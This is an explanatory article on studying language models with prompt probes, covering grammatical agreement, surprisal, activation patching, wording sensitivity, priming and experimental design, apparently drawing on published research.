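# Probing language models with prompts: methods borrowed from neuroscience and what they can show

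## What is prompt-based probing, and what does it borrow from neuroscience?

Prompt-based probing is a way of studying a language model by giving it text and measuring the response. Researchers choose each prompt, called a prompt probe, because the response bears on a specific question, such as whether the model keeps track of which noun is the subject of a sentence. The response can be the text the model generates (its completion), the probabilities behind that text, or the activity inside the network while it processes the prompt. Neuroscientists study animals and people in much the same way. They present a stimulus, record behaviour or the firing of neurons, and in some experiments stimulate or silence cells to see whether the behaviour changes.

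Language models need this treatment, even though they are engineered, because nobody wrote the rules they follow. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, developers start with random values for a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that describe the connections inside the network. An algorithm then adjusts those values over trillions of attempts to predict the next word of a text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out how odd it is that engineers understand the hardware, the software specifies every matrix multiplication, and the developers chose the training objective, yet they still can't predict what a trained model will be able to do.

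### From a prompt to the next token

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann). The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which update them. The list that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state. GPT-2 Small, from 2019, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, while Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers.

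Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part. The attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the tokens before it and adds a weighted mix of their information to that token's hidden state. This is how "bat" can lose its association with animals when "baseball" came earlier. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, through thousands of units. A unit is a single number in a layer's activity and the closest counterpart to a neuron recorded by an electrode.

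After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026), a model given "The key next to the cabinets" assigned a probability of 0.51 to "is" and 0.06 to "are".

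To produce text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If z(w) is the score of token w and T is the temperature, the probability of w is

p(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them, so in Schiffman's example "is" is 8.5 times as likely as "are". At T = 0.5 that ratio becomes its own square, about 72, and at T = 2 it shrinks to its square root, about 2.9. As T approaches 0, the draw always yields the most probable token.

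A completion is therefore one sample from a distribution, and a single strange completion may just be an unlikely sample. Researchers can read the probabilities directly if they have access to them. Otherwise, they have to estimate them by running the same prompt many times and counting how often each completion appears.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and the chat template

A base model has had only the training described so far. Given "The keys to the cabinet", it continues the sentence. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests paired with suitable replies. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. The models behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude are instruction-tuned.

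Before a message reaches an instruction-tuned model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the system's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply. These markers, which users normally don't see, change what a prompt probe measures. If the user's message is "The keys to the cabinet", the next token belongs to the start of a reply. That reply may well be a question about what the user wants to know, so the probability of "are" at that point is weak evidence about the model's grammar. Where the software allows it, a researcher can instead place the fragment at the start of the assistant's turn, so that the model continues it. The researcher can also ask the model which verb is correct, but that tests its ability to judge a sentence, which can differ from its ability to continue one. Schiffman avoided the problem by using only base models.

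### One sentence, three kinds of experiment

The fragment "The keys to the cabinet" makes a good stimulus because the simple rule of matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the wrong answer. The verb should be "are", to agree with "keys", but "cabinet" is singular. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor, and attractors sometimes cause people to make mistakes too.

Observing behaviour is the simplest experiment. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) counted a language model as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They used sentences from Wikipedia and tested LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that predates today's transformers. Their small language model made errors on 6.78% of all sentences, but on 32.6% of a sample with a single attractor, a noun between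 the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. A Google model with almost 2,000 times as many parameters still failed on 28.5% of the sample.

Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach a network this sort of grammar. That conclusion has not lasted. Schiffman tested six transformers, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-32B, on prompts whose second noun always differed in number from the subject. He measured how often a prompt with a plural subject got a higher score for plural verbs than a prompt with a singular subject. Guessing would give 0.5, and a model that simply followed the attractor would come out near 0. The six models scored between 0.81 and 0.93. (Oddly, the three GPT-2 models beat the three newer and larger ones, even on the grammatical prompts alone. The score combines present and past verb forms, so it is not an error rate and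 does not compare directly with the 2016 figures.)

Recording activity means saving the values that a network computes on the way to its answer. Linzen and colleagues did this for a small network of 50 units that they had trained to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. They fed it phrases such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". The next verb must agree with "toys" in the first phrase and with "boy" in the second. One unit tracked the number of the first noun throughout the "of" phrases. In the "that" phrases, it reset at "that" and then tracked the number of the second noun. In the longer phrase "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the unit gradually stopped representing the correct number, and the network predicted the wrong verb form.

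That match between a unit and an error is suggestive, but it is only a correlation, and the unit might reflect a computation that happens elsewhere. Researchers can find out by intervening, which they can do more precisely in a language model than in any brain experiment. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, using pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. While the model processed one sentence, they replaced the output of a single attention head with that head's output for the other sentence, a technique called activation patching. Patching one head in layer 13 shifted the verb more than patching any other head.

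Recordings from that head showed that its output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction using English sentences, then added it to the head's output while the model processed Spanish ones. This changed the predicted Spanish verb from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction changed plural verbs to singular. So the signal affects the model's answer, and English and Spanish share that signal.

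Schiffman found a similar single axis in all six of his models. Flipping the hidden state along this axis for "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. This is a preprint by one author, but the result fits well with the earlier work on Gemma. The axis is in the last few layers of every model, and in two models it is in the very last layer. By then the network has already identified which noun counts as the subject, so the experiment shows more about where the result ends up than about how the model computes it.

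Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched attention heads in five families of models and 29 languages. Each model used similar heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject. English marks agreement only in forms like "she walks", and the heads used for those forms were more like the ones used for the other languages. However, the prompts followed a rigid fill-in template and the analysis kept only cases that the model already got right, so the finding is limited to correct conjugation in fill-in exercises.

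### Two meanings of "probe"

The word "probe" can be confusing because researchers use it for two different tools. A prompt probe is an input, whereas a linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, for example to tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. Such classifiers were earlier called "diagnostic classifiers", and *Under the Hood* (2018) used them to study agreement in recurrent language models. Experiments often combine the two tools by training the classifier on hidden states that the prompts produce, but only the linear probe requires access to the model's internals. Like a neural recording, a classifier's success shows that information is present but leaves open whether the model uses it.

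### What each experiment can explain

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any system that processes information needs explaining at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a cash register solves the problem of addition. Its algorithm might use decimal or binary numbers, and its physical parts might be gears or chips.

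Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, match these levels to experiments. Work at the computational level starts from the training objective and derives predictions about behaviour. Base models learn to predict likely text, so we can expect them to do better when the correct answer is a common string, even in tasks where that should not matter. GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed this pattern. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. These figures are now dated, but deriving predictions from the training objective is still a good way to design a prompt probe.

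Behaviour can also distinguish between algorithms if the prompts are well chosen. The rules "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" give the same verb after "The keys" but different verbs after "The keys to the cabinet". Behaviour cannot show where in the model the parts involved are. For the implementation level, Ku and colleagues use recordings to map where information is located, then interventions such as activation patching to test whether the mapped parts matter.

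Ku and colleagues concede that the line between the lower two levels is blurry in a neural network. They count units and weights as the implementation, whereas Keller and Eisenmann describe the physical substrate as logic gates on a chip, which would make an attention head's job part of the algorithm. The disagreement is mostly about labels. The statement "A head in layer 13 writes the subject's number along one direction" describes both a component and a step in a procedure, and a single patching experiment provided evidence for both.

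### Where the approach came from

The study of agreement came out of psycholinguistics, which had long used carefully built sentences to learn about human grammar. In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) explicitly borrowed this approach to run controlled experiments on four networks. Two LSTMs trained on large datasets tracked syntactic structure over long stretches of text about as well as a network trained on sentences with their grammar marked up. An LSTM trained on the same small dataset as that network tracked this structure weakly or not at all. One of the two LSTMs trained on large datasets was the Google model that had failed on many attractor sentences in 2016, so a network can do badly on one test of grammar and well on others.

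Once models could follow instructions written in ordinary language, researchers could give them whole psychology experiments. Hagendorff (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, collected this work under one name; almost all of it dated from 2022 or later. It included reasoning puzzles that people often get wrong, tests of whether a model can work out what someone else believes, and personality questionnaires. Hagendorff's approach is openly behaviourist, studying the correlation between prompts and completions and leaving the network's architecture aside. He also noted that the more words a task contains, as when the stimulus is a long story, the more variants a researcher would have to test before claiming that the result holds in general.

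Contributors to LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, argued for something similar under the name "LLM psychology". They compared interpretability research, which works upwards from a network's components, to neuroscience, and wanted a top-down counterpart that would build theories of a model from its behaviour. They were more willing than strict behaviourists to infer hidden variables. They were also wary of tests designed for humans, and argued that experiments on a model that has learned to predict text should start from text prediction. Before any formal experiment, they recommended long, open-ended exploration of the model, similar to field work. This is more practical with a model than with an animal, because a researcher can replay a conversation up to any point, change one phrase and see what follows. The advantage is smaller when a company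 hosts the model and can change it without notice.

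## How is a prompt turned into a controlled experiment?

Open-ended exploration can suggest what a model does, but it usually leaves several possible explanations, which a controlled experiment can narrow down. The researcher states a hypothesis, writes prompts for which that hypothesis and its rivals predict different responses, and removes other differences between the prompts. Before collecting data, the researcher also decides how to measure and analyse the responses. Most of the methods psycholinguists use for this also work for language models. The main new difficulty is that details of wording that most people would barely notice can strongly affect a model's responses.

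### Minimal pairs and surprisal

A useful hypothesis has to be specific enough to be proven wrong. "The model understands grammar" predicts very little, but "the model matches a verb to its subject even when another noun is closer" predicts which of two verbs will be more probable in a given sentence. The standard test of such a claim is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property being studied. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" differ only in whether the subject is plural, so if the more probable verb changes, the plural caused the change. A model keeps no memory between runs unless the researcher leaves earlier text in the prompt, so the researcher can test the same model on both versions without the first affecting the second. This is hard to do with people.

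Researchers often measure the preference using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding text)

With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.60 and "is" a probability of 0.15. Their surprisals are 0.74 and 2.74 bits. The difference of 2 bits means that "are" is four times as likely as "is", since log₂ 4 = 2. The remaining probability of 0.25 belongs to other continuations, such as "were", and isn't part of the comparison.

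In their 2016 agreement experiments, Linzen and colleagues only counted whether the right verb was more probable than the wrong one. That measure treats a preference of 2 bits and a preference of 0.02 bits as equally correct, while surprisal distinguishes them. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the surprisal of the string is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. This allows researchers to score a whole sentence, or a verb that the tokenizer splits into pieces. However, longer sentences almost always have higher surprisal, as do sentences with rare words, so an experiment that compared short grammatical sentences with long ungrammatical ones would mostly measure length.

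### Factorial designs and controls

The obvious protection is to match the sentences for length and word frequency. It is rarely possible to match everything, though, and a factorial design takes care of much of what is left. Such a design crosses two or more factors so that every combination occurs. For agreement, the factors can be the number of the subject and the number of the second noun:

| Prompt | Verb if the model follows the subject | Verb if the model follows the nearest noun |
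| --- | --- | --- |
| The key to the cabinet | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |

Let D be the model's preference for "are" over "is" in bits. The effect of the subject is the average D of the two "keys" prompts minus the average D of the two "key" prompts. The effect of the second noun is the average D of the "cabinets" prompts minus that of the "cabinet" prompts. If the model mainly follows the subject but is slightly influenced by the second noun, the first effect will be large and the second small. If the model also favours "is" regardless of the nouns, perhaps because it is the more common word, this bias lowers D by the same amount in all four prompts and cancels in the subtraction. With only one prompt, the bias could be mistaken for a grammatical error or could hide one.

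*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes another case where crossing the factors is useful. The sentence "I know what the lion devoured yesterday" is grammatical without an object after "devoured" because it contains "what". If "that" replaces "what", the sentence needs an object, such as "the gazelle". Crossing the two words with the presence or absence of the object gives four sentences, two of them ungrammatical. Experimenters then check whether the two ungrammatical sentences together have a higher surprisal than the two grammatical ones. Each pair contains one "what", one "that" and one "the gazelle", so the effects of word frequency and length largely cancel out, leaving the effect of how the words combine. The survey reports that models that predict the next token generally follow this rule.

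Even a perfectly designed experiment on one sentence may produce a result that doesn't hold for others. Chang and Bergen found that models' accuracy on long-distance agreement varied with the nouns and verbs used. Researchers therefore repeat the design with many sets of words, called items, and check whether the effect holds across them.

### Reading a probability or asking a question

Once the prompts are ready, the researcher has to choose a readout. One option is to compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" directly after "The keys to the cabinet". Another is to put the fragment inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, then compare the two verbs as answers. Linguists call the second kind of response a metalinguistic judgment, meaning a judgment about language. If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, the two readouts would agree. In practice, a wrong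 answer to the question can come either from the model's grammar or from a failure to report its own predictions.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made the first systematic comparison of the two. They tested six models: three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Each model faced four tasks:

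- Predict the last word of a sentence. The items were 384 simple factual sentences and 222 taken from news articles of March 2023, which were too recent for the models to have memorised.
- Choose the more plausible of two words, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" (395 pairs).
- Judge whether a sentence is good English, one sentence at a time. Here they drew 735 minimal pairs from two collections covering many kinds of grammatical rule, for example "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".
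- Say which sentence of a pair is better, with both in view, using the same 735 pairs.

For every task, Hu and Levy compared the direct readout with three ways of asking, and they swapped the order of the options where there were two. The direct readout nearly always did at least as well as the questions, with scattered exceptions. For instance, the smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when given an instruction. Hu and Levy also measured the item-by-item correlation between the direct and prompted results, which weakened as the task and the question moved further from plain word prediction. Models that scored above chance did better when given both sentences together than when given one at a time.

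Asking a model to judge single sentences puts prompting at a slight disadvantage. The direct readout compares the two members of a pair, so a general bias cannot lower its score, whereas a prompted model that tends to answer "Yes" to everything scores 50%. Showing the model both sentences removes most of that disadvantage, but the direct readout still tended to score higher. In a small follow-up in Mandarin, however, GPT-3.5 picked the grammatical sentence about 60% of the time by direct probability and 80% of the time when Hu and Levy asked. They suggested that a model tuned mainly for English may need some Chinese text before it can sensibly score an isolated Chinese sentence.

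Five of the six models had already had some instruction tuning, so the gap is not confined to base models. None was a chat model, because OpenAI did not give access to its chat models' token probabilities at the time. All six are now several generations old, and modern models are far better at following instructions, so the size of the gap needs measuring again. There is similar evidence from GPT-4, a later and stronger model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 stories about social blunders. When asked whether the speaker had known some awkward fact, GPT-4 failed because it did not commit to an answer without near certainty. It succeeded when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know.

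Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a metalinguistic question is not good evidence that it lacks a grammatical rule. They compare this to the distinction linguists draw between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected using this distinction to excuse language models' failures. He argued that a person who slips up can recover with more time, whereas a model always computes the same probabilities, so its failures are failures of competence. His argument works best for a model that answers immediately, because models that write out intermediate steps do benefit from extra time. Hu and Levy's results show that even an immediate answer can understate the knowledge reflected in a model's probabilities.

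Researchers can't always look up the probability of a chosen token. Two days before the conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed this option from one of its remaining models. Estimating the probability from repeated samples works poorly for rare words, since a word with a probability of 0.001 will appear about once in a thousand samples.

### Predicting failures from the training objective

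Prompt probes are most convincing when they test a prediction that nobody would have made otherwise. The finding that GPT-4 has trouble counting, which Ku and colleagues used to illustrate Marr's computational level, came from research of this kind. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from an analogy with animal behaviour. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely on stored seeds much less. Language models have likewise adapted to predicting text (autoregression), so McCoy and colleagues looked for traces of that adaptation in tasks where likely text should have no advantage.

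Decoding a simple cipher is one such task. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a message given its encoded form:

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

Only one message produces a given code under a given cipher. The first factor is therefore 1 for the right message and 0 for all others, so how common the message is should not matter. But if the model computes the first factor imprecisely, several messages remain possible, and the second factor favours the most common one. In one example, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". This account predicts such errors, in which the wrong answer is still a fluent sentence.

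McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. To vary the probability of the answer, they kept the task the same and changed the text. GPT-4 decoded a cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% and 53%. The probability of the input mattered less, with GPT-4 encoding probable sentences correctly 21% of the time and improbable ones 11%. The counting task provides almost a minimal pair, because lists of 29 and 30 letters are about equally hard to count. GPT-4 did far better when the answer was "30", the more common number in text.

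They also varied how common the task was while keeping its difficulty about the same. Shifting every letter by 13 places is no harder in principle than shifting it by 12, but the 13-place shift is over 100 times more common on the internet. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no special use. GPT-4 did better on the common variants. Because the comparison holds the task's complexity roughly constant, it is stronger evidence than a low score on ciphers alone.

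Ciphers can also separate several explanations in one experiment. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode shift ciphers step by step and varied the size of the shift. A system that applied the rule exactly would score 100% at every shift. One that made occasional slips would get worse as the shift grew, because larger shifts take more steps. Memorisation should produce a spike in accuracy at the familiar shift of 13, and reliance on probability should make likely messages easier at any shift. Accuracy generally fell with larger shifts, spiked at 13, and was substantially higher for likely messages. GPT-4 therefore showed signs of all three influences, and only exact rule-following was ruled out. It decoded almost perfectly in a version of the task that used numbers, so it did not lack the basic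 ability.

The probability of the answer still affected o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, even though developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning to solve problems as well as to predict text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* The model did much better than GPT-4 on rare tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The researchers did not repeat the counting test.

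On several tasks, o1-preview scored close to 100% on both the common and rare variants, so accuracy could not show which variant was harder (a ceiling effect). McCoy and colleagues got round this in two ways. First, they made the tasks harder. For example, when the model had to sort lists of words that all began with "i", it did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Second, they counted the tokens the model used while working towards its answer, much as a psychologist might measure reaction times. The model formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for second letters. Token counts are a useful addition to accuracy when testing reasoning models, even when the company hides the reasoning.

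These results are from 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced o1-preview, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. The prediction still applies to any model that begins with next-token training. The o1 results suggest that researchers should test for the effect with harder items and token counts before concluding that it has gone.

### Priming

In a priming experiment, the researcher presents one stimulus and measures how it changes the response to the next. Psycholinguists use priming to find out which properties of a sentence people retain. For example, English speakers can describe giving with the double-object form ("The woman gave the man the book") or the prepositional form ("The woman gave the book to the man"). People who have just heard one form are more likely to use it themselves, even when talking about something else. Earlier studies of language models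 had mostly measured this effect through surprisal, which falls for a structure the model has just processed. They did not establish whether the effect is strong enough to shape the text a model writes.

Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested this on seven base models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose base models to avoid side effects of instruction tuning. Each prompt contained a complete sentence, the prime, followed by the beginning of a second, such as "The student sent the". The model completed the second sentence, and a classifier labelled the result as double-object, prepositional or neither.

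Three baselines helped isolate the effect. In the first, the model saw only the unfinished sentence, which measured how often it used each form without a prime. In the second, an unrelated sentence with neither form came first, to check whether any preceding text would produce the effect. In the third and strictest, the prime had the other form, which controlled for the possibility that any sentence about giving makes both forms more likely. Pucci and colleagues also ensured that the prime and the unfinished sentence shared no words and that their verbs were not close in meaning. For both forms, the models produced more matching completions after a matching prime than in any of these baselines. About 70% of the completions were longer than their primes, so the models were not just copying a sequence of word types.

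It is less clear which form shows stronger priming. In people, the rarer structure usually gets the bigger boost. The models already wrote the prepositional form more often, and its rate rose by more percentage points, but the double-object form rose more relative to its starting rate. For example, if one form rose from 10% to 18% and the other from 2% to 6%, the first would gain twice as many percentage points, but only the second would triple. An analysis plan should specify in advance which measure defines "stronger", because a researcher who chooses after seeing the data could reach either conclusion.

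In a second condition, the unfinished sentence reused a noun from the prime, so "gave a toy to a man" was followed by "The man sent the". Priming was stronger here, especially for the double-object form, although the increase for the prepositional form was not reliable in one of the models. Pucci and colleagues call this an effect of coherence, but the condition also repeats a word, which is known to strengthen priming in people. They acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the two effects. Varying coherence and repetition independently would do so, for example by continuing with "The boy" or "He" instead of "The man".

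Completions that copied the structure of the prime also resembled it more in meaning and wording. For Microsoft's Phi-2, the average similarity in meaning after an unrelated prime was 0.36 for completions with the same structure and 0.26 for the rest, on a scale where 1 means identical. Other models showed much the same pattern. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because it sorts the completions after the model has written them. Copying the structure might make a model more likely to copy words, or the reverse, or something about particular sentences might make both more likely.

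The classifier agreed with human labels on 86–90% of completions, but most completions had neither form, and it was less reliable on those that did have one. When it labelled a completion from the smaller EuroLLM model as prepositional, it was right only half the time. The statistical test also treats completions as independent, even though Pucci and colleagues created many of their sentences by varying a smaller set, so it probably overstates the significance of the results. The effect appeared in all seven models, which is better evidence that it is real. The team did not give the same sentences to people, so the study shows a resemblance to human priming only in the general pattern.

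### Does a result belong to the model or to the wording?

Priming shows that earlier text influences what a model writes, and that text includes the researcher's own instructions. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, noted that reversing the order of multiple-choice answers, or making trivial changes to a story, could alter a model's performance. Lin collects more examples. In one study, moral judgments changed dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". In another, models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts. Other researchers found that formatting changes could reverse the ranking of models on the same test.

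A model can fail after a small change in wording because it missed a change in meaning. Lin also cites a test of whether GPT-4 could work out what a character in a story believes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story placed an object on a box instead of in it. An object on a box is normally in plain view, so this one-word change can alter what the character knows. If so, GPT-4 failed because it ignored a difference that mattered. A good experiment therefore needs some changes that should affect the answer and some that should not.

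*StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports how relevant and irrelevant changes to prompts affected a family of models trained to attach probabilities to decisions. Removing evidence that supported an answer lowered the answer's probability in 90–97% of cases, by an average of 0.29 to 0.61 depending on the model. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing a distracting paragraph changed the probability by less than 0.015 on average. Across related formulations of the same question, probabilities deviated by an average of 0.25 in the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, and 0.04 in the largest, with 27 billion. These are the developers' own figures for models built to give consistent probabilities, and an average near zero can hide changes in opposite directions. The results show that sensitivity to wording can become small, but not that it has done so in general-purpose chat models.

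A common but mistaken remedy is to run the same prompt many times. This reduces the randomness of sampling but does nothing about the choice of wording. Suppose a researcher writes W wordings of a question and samples n answers to each. If σ²_w is the variance between wordings and σ²_s is the variance between answers to the same wording, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_w / W + σ²_s / (W × n).

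Suppose the variance between wordings is σ²_w = 0.04 and the variance between answers to the same wording is σ²_s = 0.16. With 200 answers to a single wording, the variance of the estimate is 0.0408 and the standard error is about 0.20. With ten answers to each of 20 wordings, also 200 in total, the standard error falls to about 0.05. Even a million answers to the single wording would leave it at about 0.20, because repeating a wording doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of wording.

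The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from wording, σ²_w / (σ²_w + σ²_s), which is 0.2 in this example. A value near 0 means that different wordings get much the same distribution of answers, and a value near 1 means that almost all the variance comes from the wording. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies the same calculation to a model's written reasoning. For each of 30 cases, the researchers sampled five passages of reasoning, then five probability estimates after each passage, for a total of 750 estimates per model and subject area. The intraclass correlation was the share of the variance within a case that came from the passage. Replacing the five passages with five wordings turns this into a test of prompt sensitivity.

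In an experiment with a manipulation, the average matters less than the difference between conditions. The researcher should use every wording in every condition and check whether the difference holds across wordings. For example, a study of social pressure could test several question formats, each with and without pressure. If pressure changes the answer by a similar amount in all of them, the researcher can conclude that the model responds to pressure regardless of format, at least within the range tested. If the effect appears with lettered options but not with numbered ones, it depends on the format. That dependence is also a fact about the model, and McCoy and colleagues count sensitivity to wording among the traces of next-word prediction, but it is not what the study set out to establish.

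### Reliability and validity

Psychologists distinguish reliability, whether a test gives consistent results, from validity, whether it measures what it claims to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high is reliable but not valid. Lin's workflow adapts both ideas to language models in six stages: define the claim, develop and check the test, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the data, and report the result within its limits. How much evidence the second stage requires depends on the claim:

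| Use of the model | Typical claim | Main evidence that Lin asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research tool | The model can label these texts | Agreement with human coders or another accepted standard, on texts not used to write the prompt |
| Evaluation target | The model behaves in a stable, interpretable way | Reliability, a coherent pattern across questions, and links to related behaviour |
| Human simulator | The model's answers match those of a particular population | Most of the above, plus data from that population |
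| Cognitive model | The model works in a way that resembles human thought | All of the above, plus interventions inside the network |

A common mistake, according to Lin, is to collect evidence for a claim near the top of this list and then make a claim near the bottom. For example, a correct answer to a question about a false-belief story can show that a model answers such questions correctly, but not that it reasons about minds as people do.

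Lin asks researchers to check that results are stable when they repeat the same prompt, reword it, or change the model's settings or version. These checks are still needed when the temperature is set to 0. Commercial models can still give different answers to the same prompt because of small rounding differences in the hardware or unannounced updates, and a temperature of 0 doesn't show whether rewording the prompt would change the result. GPT-4's results on several benchmarks changed substantially between March and June 2023, so researchers should record the exact model version and the date as well as the prompts.

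Validity is harder to establish, especially for tests written for people. Human conscientiousness involves effort and self-discipline, which have no clear meaning for a language model. Lin suggests measuring something observable, such as how closely the model follows instructions, and naming the measure after that. The researcher should then check whether the score predicts other behaviour, which questionnaire scores often don't. A less direct method, an adapted word-association test, did better in a 2025 study that Lin cites. Its results had correlations above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models later generated.

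The analysis also has to respect where the data came from. One model answering 40 questions in a single session resembles one participant reading 40 sentences, and treating the answers as 40 participants makes chance differences look significant. Lin recommends either averaging within each session or fitting a statistical model with separate terms for the session and the question:

score = effect of condition + session + question + remaining noise

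The same equation can also include a term for wording. Even then, a study of one or two models cannot support conclusions about language models in general, however many answers it collects.

Finally, Lin recommends preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before running the main experiment. This is arguably more important here than in human research, because data from a model is so easy to collect. A researcher can try 20 wordings of a prompt in an afternoon and report only the one that worked, which is weaker evidence than a result from a wording chosen in advance. Prompts do need some trial and error, so Lin proposes first registering the plan for developing the test, then registering the experiment that uses it. The report should include the wordings the researcher abandoned. The workflow is demanding, and Lin does not show that studies that follow it replicate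 more often. Much of its statistical advice comes from research on people and applies to models by analogy.

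## What do open-ended completions reveal?

Open-ended completions can reveal behaviour that nobody predicted. Researchers give a model a short opening, let it write freely, and look for patterns across many completions. A test with fixed answers, such as comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" to study grammar, only covers what its author thought to ask. It would never show, for example, that one family of models often drifts into multiple-choice exam questions and another into Bible study. Psychologists use similar open-ended methods with people, such as asking for the first word that comes to mind or for a story about an ambiguous picture. These methods can reveal more than a fixed test, but the findings are harder to interpret.

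### How free text becomes data

Since one completion is a single random draw, an open-ended experiment has to estimate a distribution, such as how often a model writes about each topic. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, did this for 16 models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They chose models with published weights so that no hidden system prompt could influence the text. They sampled text, removed repetition, labeled the topics and compared the results. The choices made at each step can bias the outcome.

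For the sampling, they wrote 36 openings that name no topic, six in each of six styles:

| Style | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Conversational softener | "Actually," |
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step." |
| Declarative | "I want to learn about something." |
| Rhetorical question | "Shall we explore something?" |
| Expository | "This study analyzes" |
| Punctuation only | "?" |

The models received these openings without a chat template and wrote 16,000 completions each, 256,000 in total. A sample this large can catch rare behaviour. Something that happens in one completion in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples, but almost no chance of being absent from 16,000. Kwon and Zou set the temperature to 1, but they also used a top-p of 0.9, which limits each draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. This excludes the least likely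 continuations, so the samples understate how strange the text can get.

Models that run without a template sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. Kwon and Zou looked for phrases of at least 10 characters that occurred at least five times in a row and made up at least 5% of the text. They cut the text where the repetition began and analysed the repeated phrases separately.

GPT-OSS-120B then labelled each text with a category, such as mathematics, and a subcategory, such as topology. The researchers had tried extracting keywords, which failed on proofs and code, and labelling about 100 texts by hand, which was slow and unreliable. Since GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the 16 models studied, they had Claude and Gemini models relabel 32,768 of the texts. Any two labellers gave the same category to 72–75% of these texts, and the most common categories in each family stayed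 largely the same. The choice of labeller is therefore unlikely to explain large differences between families, but it could explain small differences between neighbouring categories, such as medicine and biology.

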